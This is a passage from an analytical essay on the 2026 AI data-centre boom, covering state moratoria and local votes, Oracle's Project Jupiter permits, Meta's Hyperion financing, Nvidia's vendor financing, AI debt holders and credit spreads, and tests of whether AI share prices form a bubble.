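In July 2026 New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on large data centres. Governor Kathy Hochul's order pauses state permits for up to a year while regulators write rules on energy, water and the environment (ABC News, *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*, 2026). The pause holds up $10 billion of development, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). That is about a quarter of the cost of one 1 GW campus, and developers had mostly chosen other states for the largest data centres anyway.

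Lawmakers in at least a dozen states had proposed moratoria by then, but few made much progress. The closest to passing was in Maine, where the governor, Janet Mills, vetoed it because it would have blocked a data centre in a town that was struggling after its mill closed. Opponents say such bans cost jobs and help China. Hochul's Republican challenger, Bruce Blakeman, wanted to let local governments make their own deals.

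Local governments and their voters have been more willing to reject data centres. On November 3, voters in ten states decided nearly 40 ballot measures on data centres, and the industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). The other measures banned data centres or stopped planned ones. Across all the measures, 77 percent of voters voted against development. These results don't measure national opinion, because more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, which people organise where opposition is already strong. But developers need permission to build in those places.

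Data centres were also an issue in the larger races. Barrett (2026), in *Voters elected governors to curb data centers*, describes power bills as an election problem for the AI industry. Democrats who had promised to rein in data centres swept races for governor and Congress, according to Canary Media's *Voters gave a big middle finger to data centers* (2026). The president's party usually loses ground in midterm elections, so it is hard to tell how many votes the issue changed. Still, the winners have promised to restrict data centres, and the economist Paul Krugman expects such opposition to slow the boom.

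The IEA's scenarios for world data-centre capacity in 2030 range from 158 to 305 GW. *Data Centers: Benefits vs Costs and Risks* (Charles Collyns, 2026) lists political resistance to construction among the reasons for the wide range.

### Project Jupiter

Oracle's largest planned data centre shows how a single permit can hold up a very large investment. Project Jupiter, near Santa Teresa in southern New Mexico, is a 2.45 GW campus that Oracle will rent and OpenAI will use. Its developers put its value at up to $165 billion.

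In March Oracle supported a plan for gas-fired power plants on the site, separate from the local grid. Pitcock (2026) argued in *Building a Sustainable Future in New Mexico* that residents' bills would not rise and that Oracle would pay all of the campus's energy costs. The plants needed a 17-mile pipeline from the El Paso area. It would cost $60 million and carry 400,000 dekatherms of gas a day, according to KANW's *NM state land commissioner rejects application for gas pipeline* (2026). At 50 percent efficiency, that much gas would generate about 2.4 GW, almost exactly what the campus is designed to draw.

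Only about 0.6 miles of the pipeline route crosses state land. Stephanie Garcia Richard, the state land commissioner, refused permission for that stretch in March. The developers then replaced the turbines and diesel generators in their plan with Bloom's fuel cells, which Oracle (2026) presented to regulators as a cleaner option. But the fuel cells need the same pipeline, and Garcia Richard refused again in July. Bowling (2026) reports in *New Mexico land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter-related pipeline* that she called the burden on water, other natural resources and the surrounding community "extreme". Oracle said then that the project was still on schedule and would create 4,000 construction jobs.

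A month later, the pipeline company moved its expected start date from August 15, 2026 to February 1, 2027, according to The Next Web's *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (2026). The campus also needs an air-quality permit. In September the state Supreme Court rejected an environmental group's challenge and let the permitting process resume (Salas, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*, 2026). The permit was still undecided at the end of October, while crews kept building, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026).

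Oracle has considered trucking in gas at about four times the price of pipeline gas. It has done this for more than a year at a site near Salt Lake City, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Paying the extra makes financial sense if the campus would otherwise sit idle. If pipeline gas costs $3 per dekatherm, trucked gas for the whole campus would add about $1.3 billion a year. On the break-even assumptions used earlier, the capital cost of 2.45 GW is about $21.6 billion a year, whether or not the chips are running. Logistics are probably the harder problem, because a trailer carries only a few hundred dekatherms and the full campus would need something like a thousand deliveries a day. Trucks could more plausibly supply the first building.

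### Does scarce power prevent overbuilding?

One view is that the power shortage protects the industry from overbuilding. Companies can't install chips faster than utilities can connect data centres, so a speculative project with no power tends to fail before anyone buys its most expensive equipment. High rents and full data centres in 2026 fit this view.

The opposite worry is that companies will be left with chips they have paid for and can't use. This had already happened by November 2025, when Nadella said Microsoft had chips in storage that it could not plug in. That month, two new data centres in Santa Clara, California, were also standing empty while the city's utility upgraded its network. On a 1 GW campus, the computing equipment alone costs about $600 million a month, counting repayment and a return on the investment. A hyperscaler can limit its losses by sending the chips to another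 site or delaying its order, but a company with one campus and a fixed debt schedule has fewer options.

Both accounts are right about different companies, but neither covers much of what happens later in the decade. The power shortage delays new supply but doesn't cancel it. The lines and power stations that utilities approve today will open around 2030, whatever the demand for AI is by then. In the meantime, the shortage keeps rents high and encourages more companies to join the queue for grid connections. Scarce power therefore makes a glut less likely in 2027 but may make one more likely in 2030. *The AI Boom Is Becoming a Credit Bet* (Bazilian, 2026) lists whether the buildout can physically be powered among the unresolved questions.

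### What would keep its value

After a bust, the most useful power asset might be the grid connection, because a new owner could skip years of waiting for one. Other customers would soon use lines and substations near a growing city, but they might not need the same equipment beside a remote campus. A pipeline serving a remote campus could also go unused, since it can't be moved.

Turbines can be moved, and buyers are currently short of them. But AI developers account for much of that shortage, so in a downturn resale prices would fall just as owners needed to sell. Fuel cells are modular and easier to move, but the parts that generate electricity wear out after roughly five years. A power plant with a grid connection could sell to other customers, but one built off the grid to serve a single campus, as at Project Jupiter, would need a connection first.

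Lenders are unlikely to recover much from these assets, since grid works make up only about 5 percent of the cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's representative campus. Households might do better, because a surplus of power stations would lower wholesale and capacity prices. Investors would take the loss on stations owned by independent companies, but customers would still be paying through their bills for those owned by regulated utilities.

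## How the spending is financed and who holds the debt

Lenders played only a small part in the first years of the boom. Through 2024, the largest technology companies covered most of their capex from operating cash flow, the cash a business brings in after its running costs, according to *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, a Chicago Booth article by the finance scholar Stefan Hepp. *Financing the AI boom*, a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) bulletin by Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), found that the five hyperscalers also had much less debt, relative to their assets, than other American companies.

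### Spending overtakes cash flow

Van Nieuwerburgh projected in September that the five companies' 2026 capex would exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. He expects them to spend more than $800 billion, which even fast-growing cloud profits can't cover.

Free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure, has turned negative at Alphabet and Meta, as Stanciuc reported in October. Neither company is making a loss, because the spending is deducted from profit gradually, as depreciation. But each now has to draw on its savings or raise money from outside.

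Oracle is in a weaker position. It spent $28.5 billion on capex in the first quarter of its financial year, its free cash flow was minus $5.4 billion, and its managers don't expect free cash flow to turn positive until the second half of the 2028 financial year, according to 中财网's *Oracle AI烧钱债务危机警报 CDS飙至历史高位* (2026). It already owes $125.3 billion.

The simplest way to borrow is to sell bonds. Hepp estimates that the hyperscalers sold about $28 billion in bonds a year from 2020 to 2024, then $120 billion in 2025. They sold more than that in the first half of 2026.

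When hyperscalers issue bonds, everyone can see the debt. Van Nieuwerburgh argues that investors value Meta as a fast-growing software company, at a higher multiple of its profits than they would pay for a company with a lot of heavy infrastructure. A large, visible debt could threaten both that valuation and Meta's credit rating. So the hyperscalers also rent data centres that other companies have borrowed to build. He cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that outside investors will supply more than half of the $2.9 trillion that the hyperscalers' extra computing needs will cost between 2025 and 2028. About $800 billion of this would come from private credit, $200 billion from corporate bonds and $150 billion from structured finance, in which banks package the income from many assets and sell it to investors.

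### Meta's Hyperion deal

The best-known example is Hyperion, a campus of about 2 GW that Meta is developing in Louisiana at a cost of around $30 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh traces the deal in detail:

1. Meta owned the whole project at first. It sold 80 percent to the private credit firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion and kept 20 percent.
2. Their joint venture, Beignet, sold $27 billion of bonds in October 2025. The bond manager Pimco was the largest buyer.
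3. Meta will be the only tenant. It has signed five successive four-year leases, the first of which starts in 2029 and the last of which ends in 2049, when the bonds mature.
4. Meta can leave at the end of any lease, or give up part of the campus. The owners would then put the property up for sale, and if it fetched less than an agreed minimum, Meta would pay the difference.

The promise in the last step is called a residual value guarantee. If the agreed minimum were $18 billion when Meta left and the best offer were $10 billion, Meta would owe $8 billion. Meta would be most likely to leave when it had too much computing capacity. Other companies would probably have too much as well, so the property would sell for a low price and Meta would owe a lot. According to MBI Deep Dives' *The coming debt deluge?*, the guarantee covers the first 16 years of operation, the length of four leases.

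The guarantee made the deal possible. Meta wanted short leases because it can't know how much computing it will need in the 2040s, while lenders wanted 20 years of predictable income. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reported that lenders competed hard for the business once Meta offered the guarantee. The rating agency S&P rated the bonds A+, one notch below Meta's own rating.

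The venture's bonds paid 6.58 percent, which Van Nieuwerburgh thinks is at least a percentage point more than Meta would have paid on its own bonds. That extra point adds over $5 billion of interest over the bonds' life, which Meta will cover through its rent. In return, Meta keeps the $27 billion of debt off its balance sheet, because it owns only a minority of the venture.

The later leases and the guarantee don't appear there either. Under American accounting rules, a company records this kind of obligation only once it becomes probable, which in practice means a likelihood of about 70 percent. If Meta has a 60 percent chance of renewing and a 40 percent chance of leaving, it records neither obligation, even though it must do one or the other and either will cost it money. Van Nieuwerburgh called this a "probability vacuum" in an interview on a Brookings podcast, according to the Chinese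 transcript in 许's *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%，是铁路时代1.6倍、互联网时代的3倍*. He also said that Meta has followed the rules and that the rules are at fault.

### High debt on the project, low debt at the tenant

Debt pays for 90 percent of Hyperion. More typical data-centre projects borrow 70 to 80 percent of the cost of the buildings and power equipment, which is normal for property and infrastructure. At the end of 2025, Meta's own debt was only 25 percent of its debt and equity combined, or 4 percent if the equity is measured at its stock-market value.

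Both sets of figures can be right because lenders and hyperscalers pay for different things. In the campus budget given earlier, buildings and power for 2 GW cost about $27 billion, close to Hyperion's entire $30 billion. The chips would cost about another $55 billion, and hyperscalers have mostly bought those with their own money. Hyperion's debt is therefore 90 percent of the venture's assets but only about a third of the campus's full cost, including computers.

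Keeping data-centre projects off a company's balance sheet can hide a lot of debt. A hypothetical company with $75 billion of debt and $225 billion of equity has a debt ratio of 25 percent. If it had to count one project like Hyperion as its own, the ratio would rise to 31 percent, which would worry few people. With four such projects, it would rise to 45 percent.

The Hyperion project's high debt leaves it little room for error. If the project's value fell by 10 percent, the owners' stake would be worth nothing. According to 许, the venture's income covers its debt payments about 1.15 times, so if income fell by more than about 13 percent, it could not pay them in full. Without Meta's guarantee, the loan would be reckless, and the lenders are in effect relying more on Meta than on the building.

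### Leases that haven't started

Most off-balance-sheet commitments are simpler than Hyperion. A company records a lease on its balance sheet when it moves in, so a lease on an unfinished data centre appears only in the notes to its accounts. Early in 2026, Moody's counted $970 billion of lease commitments at the hyperscalers, of which $660 billion was off their balance sheets. S&P counted a similar $675 billion for leases the hyperscalers had signed but not begun. Bloomberg's October count was $1.3 trillion. The three counts may not cover exactly the same commitments, but differences in definition alone probably wouldn't double the total. Oracle accounts for $288 billion, more than twice its reported debt.

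Tenants are firmly committed to this rent, but they haven't started paying all of it, because they owe nothing until a building is ready. The landlords' lenders face a risk because hyperscalers also own many data centres. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that if demand for computing fell, hyperscalers could move their work into the buildings they own and let leases lapse.

AI labs can't borrow this way on their own credit, so they rely on guarantees from other companies. In June 2026, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate company that owns and borrows against one project, to raise $35 billion for Anthropic's computing. The SPV buys chips and leases them to Anthropic, whose payments service the debt. If Anthropic stopped paying, the SPV would sell the chips, and Broadcom, which makes them, has promised to cover any shortfall on the senior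 notes, which are repaid first. Lenders therefore charged only slightly more than they would charge Broadcom. Holders of the junior notes could recover money only from the sale of the chips, which lose their value quickly.

Hepp sees a flaw in this arrangement because Broadcom gets part of its revenue from AI chips, so the conditions in which Anthropic couldn't pay would also hurt Broadcom. He compares Broadcom to the insurers who guaranteed mortgage bonds before 2008 and couldn't pay when many of the bonds failed together.

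Deals like this have made it easy to raise money, at least for the strongest lab. Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's plans in August that financing was unlikely to be the first limit on the growth of computing.

### How Nvidia pays its customers

Amazon's and Alphabet's investments in Anthropic are one form of vendor financing. A supplier can also lend to its customers or guarantee their debts. Nvidia invests in its customers and backs their borrowing on such a scale that people have called it the central bank of AI.

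Suppose, with invented numbers, that Nvidia buys $1 billion of new shares in a neocloud. The neocloud borrows another $4 billion from banks, which lend partly because Nvidia has promised to rent any computing capacity the neocloud can't sell. The neocloud spends all $5 billion on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia reports $5 billion of sales and doesn't count its $1 billion investment as a cost, because it received shares in return. The neocloud then rents the chips to an AI lab for $1.5 billion a year. This is enough to repay their cost over five years at a 10 percent return, so the neocloud also reports healthy growth.

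Whether any of this growth is real depends on where the lab gets its $1.5 billion. If the money comes from businesses and subscribers, Nvidia has merely helped a sound customer expand sooner. If it comes from selling shares, some of them to Nvidia, two companies have reported growth before anyone outside the industry has bought anything. If the lab runs out of money in the third year, Nvidia has to pay for the idle chips two years after it booked the profit on them.

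Nvidia owns shares in CoreWeave and has agreed to buy up to $6.3 billion of its unsold capacity at a fixed price through 2032 (Nolan, 2026, *The AI industry's favorite lender is back in business*). This gives CoreWeave a minimum income that banks can lend against. Nvidia also guarantees the rent on some neoclouds' data centres.

In August, Nvidia made its largest known guarantee, agreeing to back $105 billion of financing for PORTS-Pike, an Ohio campus that the AI lab OpenAI will use. OpenAI promised to install only Nvidia's equipment there. The guarantee takes effect only when the financing, land, power and equipment orders are under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). This condition protects Nvidia if the campus never gets started, but Nvidia could still have to pay if the campus opens and doesn't earn enough.

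Vendor financing is common in many industries. Car makers lend to people who buy their cars, and the demand is real because the buyers repay out of their wages. A chip maker can also reasonably guarantee the obligations of a young company that has reliable customers but a short credit history. Vendor financing overstates demand when the buyer wouldn't have ordered without the supplier's help and can repay only if that help continues. From outside, sound and unsound vendor financing can look the same for years. Lucent and Nortel, which made telephone equipment, reported strong sales to customers they had lent to until those customers failed.

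### How much of the demand is Nvidia's own money

By the end of July, Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in AI labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and its stakes across the industry came to about twice that. It had also disclosed up to $164.5 billion of guarantees and other commitments to support new data centres, and had invested or agreed to invest more than $7 billion in AI cloud companies. Parekh (2026) reports these figures in *AI: Nvidia’s $170 Billion Neocloud Safety Net*, citing The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*.

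Nvidia holds roughly $100 billion in stakes in other companies and sells more than $75 billion of data-centre equipment a quarter. Even if every dollar of those stakes had come back as orders, they would explain only about four months of sales, and Nvidia built them up over a much longer period. Most of its chips go to hyperscalers, which don't need its financing, so its investments are not creating the boom. Its guarantees matter more because they let customers borrow from other lenders, and neoclouds with weak credit may be unable to place orders without them.

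Nvidia could also afford heavy losses. It made $64.9 billion of net income in its third quarter, so honouring all $164.5 billion of commitments and getting nothing back would cost it seven or eight months' profit at that rate. But its profits would fall if so many of its customers were failing.

The arrangement came under strain in the autumn. In September, Nvidia was in talks with insurers about loans backed by its chips, which suggests it wanted others to share the lending (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia talks to insurers about loans backed by its AI chips*). In October, the neocloud Firmus failed to find enough buyers for its public share sale, and Nvidia began discussing whether to support it (Dina, 2026, *Huang*). That month, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called demand for neoclouds "off the charts". The failed sale seems at odds with his claim, though demand for computing is different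 from demand for neocloud shares.

Huang resigned in November. The interim chief executive, Colette Kress, seemed likely to cut back the financing. *'I don't even need you guys'* (Dina, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Huang had already begun cutting it back himself after a record 129 venture deals. Investors and start-ups told Nolan they feared the funding would stop. The board reinstated Huang on November 23, less than two weeks after he left, and Nvidia's shares rose about 30 percent in a day.

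Some of that was relief about Huang's leadership in general. But customers who didn't depend on Nvidia for money would have had little reason to worry about who ran it. Chittum (2026) notes in *A selloff, a POTUS, or a recession* that people still worry, as they did before the crisis, that Nvidia's financing hides the true state of demand, and that Huang's return makes the financing less likely to end.

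### Who holds the debt

Nobody has a complete list of who has lent to the AI industry. Hepp's estimates for 2026 are the most detailed, but they leave out leases that have not yet started and Nvidia's guarantees.

| Kind of debt | Amount ($ billion) | Main lenders | What lenders rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' ordinary bonds | 520 | Bond funds, insurers, pension funds | The company as a whole |
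| Loans to data-centre projects | 250 | Banks and other project lenders | Rent from the tenants |
| Private credit | 200 | Private credit funds | Varies with the deal |
| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | 60 | Insurers, pension funds | Income from a pool of assets |
| Loans to specialist computing companies | 35 | Specialist lenders | GPUs and other equipment |

These debts total a little over $1 trillion, about half of it owed directly by companies that are very unlikely to default. Hepp estimated the private credit figure because the funds don't publish enough data to calculate it.

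He also worked out who would lose money in a severe downturn, and put the permanent losses at $60 billion to $140 billion, or roughly 6 to 13 percent of the total. Banks make many of the loans, but they usually have first claim on the income, so the early losses would be absorbed by private credit funds, the pension plans and endowments that invest in them, and insurers owned by private equity firms. Traditional insurers hold safer debt. Its market price could fall a long way, but they would probably get most of their money back if they held it to maturity.

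In the Brookings interview, Van Nieuwerburgh gave a more worrying preliminary estimate of about $1.4 trillion in debt issued against structures like Hyperion, with $700 billion to $800 billion of it at banks. Hepp's total for everything except the hyperscalers' own bonds is only about $545 billion. Different definitions could explain part of the gap, but the two counts still disagree about how much of the debt banks hold, which is what a regulator would most want to know. The same loss does far more damage at a bank than at a private credit fund, because banks fund about 90 percent of their assets with debt, compared with about half for private credit funds. Banks also lend to those funds, so losses on loans made outside the banking system can still reach banks.

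Investors may be less diversified than they think. A pension plan might own Microsoft shares, a stake in a data-centre fund and a private credit fund that lends to neoclouds, and list them under separate headings, but all three depend on demand for AI computing. Shares in data-centre landlords used to move only about half as much as the stock market, but Van Nieuwerburgh found that in recent years they have moved about as much as the market.

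The length of the loans is more reassuring, at least for buildings. Torsten Slok (2026), Apollo's chief economist, argues that pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds are supplying long-term money that suits long-lived assets, whereas the boom of the late 1990s relied on the stock market and short-term bank loans. Apollo is a large lender to the industry, so Slok has an interest in the argument, but Van Nieuwerburgh makes a similar point about 2008. Investment vehicles at that time funded long mortgages with short-term borrowing that lenders could refuse to renew, while Hyperion's bonds last as long as its leases.

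The argument doesn't work for chips, because their lives are much shorter. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, has suggested that AI companies sell fewer long-term bonds and more medium-term ones, because he was concerned about the pressure on government bonds. Shorter bonds would also match the life of the chips better, but companies would have to refinance them sooner, possibly during a downturn.

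### What lenders charged in late 2026

A credit default swap (CDS) is insurance against a borrower's default, and its price shows how worried lenders are. On December 4, the yearly price of five-year swaps on Oracle's debt reached a record 384.87 basis points (about 3.85%), according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*, a summary of a Reuters report. At that price, insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt costs about $385,000 a year. The record was almost double the level Oracle's swaps reached in the 2008 financial crisis.

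Traders use a simple approximation to turn the price into a chance of default:

Yearly chance of default ≈ CDS spread / (1 − share of the debt that lenders would recover)

If lenders would recover 40 percent of their money in a default, as is usually assumed, Oracle's credit default swap spread implies a 6.4 percent chance of default each year, or a little over a quarter across five years. The true odds are probably lower, because swap sellers charge for bearing risk as well as for expected losses. Banks that have lent to data centres leased to Oracle may also buy Oracle swaps to protect themselves, which pushes up the price.

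Similarly, Oracle's bonds due in 2031 yielded 8.47 percent on the same day, although S&P still rates the company BBB-, the lowest investment grade. Many funds may hold only investment-grade bonds, so one more downgrade could force them to sell. The cost of insuring the debt of SpaceX, which owns xAI, against default also hit a record in November. Duprey (2026) describes both companies' debt as priced like junk in *The Cost of Insuring SpaceX and Oracle Against Default Just Hit Record*.

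CoreWeave's bonds yielded more than 15 percent in October, after a week in which its shares and those of two other neoclouds, Nebius and IREN, fell by 15 to 20 percent. On the earlier break-even figures, a neocloud that paid 15 percent on all its capital instead of 10 would have to charge about a sixth more per GPU-hour. A fall in a neocloud's bonds doesn't raise the cost of its existing loans, but it does raise the cost of financing the new data centres it needs to grow.

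Lenders worry far less about the strongest borrowers. PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026) reported in the summer that Hyperion's bonds trade closer to US government debt than to other AI debt. So lenders have distinguished between companies that could repay with income from their other businesses and those that can repay only if AI is profitable, rather than panicking about AI debt in general.

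### The worried and the calm

Van Nieuwerburgh is more cautious than some headlines about his work. He doesn't call the boom a bubble, and he thinks it is too early to say that it threatens the financial system. He objects that nobody can see who owes what to whom, so nobody can tell whether a bust would resemble 2001, when share prices collapsed but banks survived, or the 2008 financial crisis. Asad Ramzanali's report for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, *After the AI Crash*, goes further and urges the government to prepare for a crisis before one begins. He discussed the report in April on The Capitol Forum's podcast *Is the AI Boom About to Go Bust?* (2026).

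In the January BIS bulletin, Aldasoro and colleagues took a calmer view, judging the risks to financial stability "moderate". They found that private credit funds had lent just over $200 billion to AI companies, almost 8 percent of all the funds' loans. Only about a fifth of funds had lent to AI companies, and the average fund had about 5 percent of its lending there. However, the bulletin's figures rely on a data provider's categories of AI, big data and cloud companies, which include many businesses that don't own data centres and could miss a property company that does.

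Several of the bulletin's reassuring findings now look weaker. Analysts it cited expected yearly spending on American data centres to rise by between $100 billion and $225 billion over five years. The four largest hyperscalers alone plan to spend at least $300 billion more in 2026 than in 2025, and although some of that is abroad or unrelated to AI, the forecast was clearly too low. The bulletin also found that AI companies paid about the same for private loans as other borrowers, 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark rate compared with 6.1. Aldasoro and colleagues thought this was hard to reconcile with the soaring price of AI shares, and suggested that either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were overestimating the profits. By December, neoclouds and Oracle were paying much more to borrow and their shares had fallen, so perhaps both lenders and shareholders had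 been too optimistic about those companies.

Josh Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, is not alarmed about the debt, but he thinks the stock market looks like a bubble. He expects most of the damage from a bust to come through falling share prices and lost investment. He says fragile financing could make the damage worse but is much harder to assess. The autumn's data have not made it easier to assess, because the two best estimates of the banks' share of the debt are so far apart.

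Some evidence also goes against the pessimists. Advait Arun, an early critic of data-centre finance, had feared a "maturity wall", with too many loans falling due at once. By the summer he thought the danger had eased because long bonds like Hyperion's had delayed repayment, though he still worried that so much depends on so few companies. Lenders have also bought bonds in record sales, and there has been no major default.

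That record provides little evidence about the guarantees, because hardly anyone has had to rely on one yet. Hyperion's first lease doesn't begin until 2029, and Meta could first leave at the end of a lease in 2033.

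## Whether AI share prices are a bubble

Lenders to the AI industry get back a fixed sum if all goes well. Shareholders own whatever profit is left over, much of it many years away, so share prices depend far more than the value of the debt on what people believe about AI's future. The American stock market reached a record on October 6, 2026, then fell by more than a tenth in a little over six weeks. AI shares led both the rise and the fall.

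### Why a bubble is hard to see

Take a share that will pay a dividend of D next year. If the dividend then grows by g a year for ever, and investors want a return of r, the discounted dividends add up to:

Price = D / (r − g)

Suppose r, the required return, is 8 percent. The share is then worth 20 times next year's dividend if dividends grow 3 percent a year, 25 times if they grow 4 percent, and 33 times if they grow 5 percent. Someone who expects 5 percent should pay two-thirds more than someone who expects 3 percent, and nobody can tell from the accounts published so far which of them is right. The required return matters just as much. If it rises from 8 to 9 percent while growth stays at 5 percent, the price drops from 33 times the dividend to 25. Many AI companies pay small dividends or none, but the same reasoning applies to the profits they will eventually pay out to shareholders.

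An analyst who thinks a fair price is 25 times the dividend will call a share trading at 33 times its dividend overpriced. Wang and Chen note the economist Eugene Fama's objection that any such comparison tests the analyst's model and the market together, so it can't show which of them is wrong.

Sceptics can't easily correct a price they think is too high. A short seller borrows a share, sells it for $100 and hopes to buy it back later for $50. If the price goes to $200 first, the short seller has lost $100 a share and may have to buy it back at that loss, even if the price later falls. Many pessimists stay out, which leaves optimists to set the price.

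### Prices compared with profits

The price-earnings ratio divides a company's market value by its yearly profit. In March 2000, at the top of the dot-com boom, the S&P 500 index of large American companies traded at about 25 times the profits that analysts expected over the next year. The index began 2026 at about 22 times expected profits, and its price had risen 14 percent by October 6. If profit forecasts had not changed, that rise would have returned the ratio to its 2000 level. If forecasts had risen as fast as prices, the ratio would have stayed at about 22.

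The economist Robert Shiller divides share prices by average inflation-adjusted profits over the past ten years, so that one very good year has little effect. His ratio peaked at about 44 around the start of 2000 and was near 40 at the end of 2025. Because a ten-year average changes slowly, October's record prices probably took the ratio close to its old peak.

Government bonds were also an attractive alternative to shares. A buyer who pays 25 times profit gets $4 of profit a year for every $100 invested. On October 6 a ten-year US government bond yielded about 5.3 percent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026). Shareholders were relying on growth to make up the difference and compensate them for the risk.

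The market as a whole was expensive, but Nvidia, the company at the centre of the boom, looked much cheaper, at least by this measure. The table compares it with Cisco, which made the equipment that ran the early internet and was briefly the world's most valuable company in 2000. Nvidia's profit in the table is its quarterly net income multiplied by four.

| Company and date | Market value ($ billion) | Yearly profit ($ billion) | Price-earnings ratio |
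|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, March 2000 | about 550 | 2.7 | about 200 |
| Nvidia, November 2022 | about 420 | 2.7 | about 155 |
| Nvidia, October 2026 | almost 6,000 | 260 | 23 |
| Nvidia, November 20, 2026 | about 3,500 | 260 | 13 |

The last row subtracts $2.5 trillion for the fall in Nvidia's market value since its peak. Baker (2026) wrote in *The AI Bubble* that the company had lost more than this, so the true ratio was probably even lower. In four years Nvidia's market value rose about 14-fold and its profit more than 90-fold, though the starting year, 2022, was a bad one for the company.

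Nvidia's shares traded at 23 times profit in October, which is low for a mania, but that ratio is a good guide only if the profit lasts. Nvidia's profit comes mostly from its customers' capital spending. If the hyperscalers had built so much that this profit was about to halve, buyers in October were paying 46 times what the company could sustain. This is why shares in cyclical industries often look cheapest just before profits fall.

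Anthropic has no steady profit, so its price has to be compared with its sales. Its market value briefly passed $2 trillion on its first day of trading, according to NPR's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026). That was about 25 times its revenue run rate of $81 billion. For a buyer at that price to earn 10 percent a year for five years, the company would have to be worth $3.2 trillion at the end. If it kept a quarter of its revenue as profit and investors paid 25 times that profit, it would need about $515 billion of revenue, which means growing by 45 percent a year. This is possible, since Anthropic grew by 47 percent in the third quarter alone, but it would give the buyer only an ordinary return.

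### Tests that look for a pattern in prices

Other tests try to avoid the argument about fair value by looking at how prices move. Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu set out the best-known one in *Testing for Multiple Bubbles* (2015). In a simplified form, it fits this equation to a series of prices, or of prices divided by dividends:

p(t) = a + φ × p(t − 1) + noise

If φ is 1, the series wanders with no tendency to speed up, which is how share prices normally behave. If φ is greater than 1, each rise tends to produce a bigger one, and the series is explosive. A bubble should be explosive because buyers need compensation for the risk that it bursts. If they want 8 percent a year and think there is a one-in-five chance each year of losing the whole bubble, it must grow by 35 percent in each year that it survives.

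The test repeats the calculation for many different start and end dates, because a single calculation over a century of data can miss a bubble. It then compares the strongest result with what chance would produce. On American data going back to 1871, it identified the rises before the crashes of 1929, 1987 and 2000. But it first flagged the dot-com boom in the mid-1990s, so anyone who sold then would have missed several years of gains.

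For AI shares, the result probably depends on what the price is divided by. Nvidia's share price rose so steeply that the test would probably classify it as explosive. But its price-earnings ratio fell over the same four years, so the test would be unlikely to detect explosive growth in the ratio. Anyone using the test therefore still has to decide which measure of fundamentals to compare the price with.

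Physicists who study finance use a related method, the log-periodic power law, to look for prices that rise faster and faster, with swings that come closer and closer together. They treat this pattern as a sign that buyers are copying one another. Newer versions add a measure of hype taken from news and other text. Wang and Chen include both in their proposed set of tests, but warn that the method needs careful calibration and that a measure of hype does not measure value.

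In *Bubbles for Fama* (2019), Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You studied what usually happens after an industry's shares soar. In American data from 1926 to 2014, they found 40 cases in which an industry's shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by 100 percentage points. In 21 of them, the shares fell by at least 40 percent at some point in the next two years. But average returns after a steep rise were not unusually low, because the industries that escaped a crash often kept rising.

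The chance of a crash was about one in five after an industry had beaten the market by 50 percentage points, one in two after 100 points and four in five after 150.

AI shares as a group rose more slowly than the cases in that study. Furman calculates that seven companies central to the buildout more than tripled in value in the four years after ChatGPT's launch, while the rest of the market rose by about half. If the gains were spread evenly, the seven rose at least 73 percent every two years, about 50 points more than the other companies. Based on the historical record, a gain of that size implies a crash risk of roughly one in five. Nvidia easily passed the higher threshold in 2023 and 2024, but the study's odds are for industries, and single companies are more volatile.

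Greenwood and colleagues also found that heavy sales of new shares made a crash more likely. 2026 looks worrying on that measure, because SpaceX and then Anthropic each set the record for the largest public share offering.

In May, Wang and Chen described AI as a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They see the signs of a bubble in highly valued private AI labs, speculative data-centre projects and application companies with thin profits. They think the largest listed companies have the revenue and high margins to support much of their share price. They rely more on this kind of business evidence than on price patterns, which seems right because price patterns can settle so little. The difference between these groups of companies also helps to explain why debates about "the AI bubble" make little progress, since one side is talking about Nvidia and the other about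 start-ups.

### How a fair price can rise and then fall

A share price can rise steeply and then collapse even if nobody has been foolish. Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi explain how in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), and apply their explanation to American railways before the Civil War and to the internet.

Uncertainty about growth is part of the explanation, because it raises a share's fair price. Suppose a share's dividend will grow indefinitely at either 3 or 5 percent a year, with equal odds. If investors require a return of 8 percent, the share is worth 20 times its dividend in the first case and 33 times in the second, so a fair price today is about 27 times. If everyone knew growth would be 4 percent, the share would be worth only 25 times its dividend. The average is higher because 5 percent growth would add about 8 to that multiple, while 3 percent growth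 would subtract only 5. If growth then proves to be 3 percent, the price falls by about a quarter, even though 27 was a fair price given what buyers knew.

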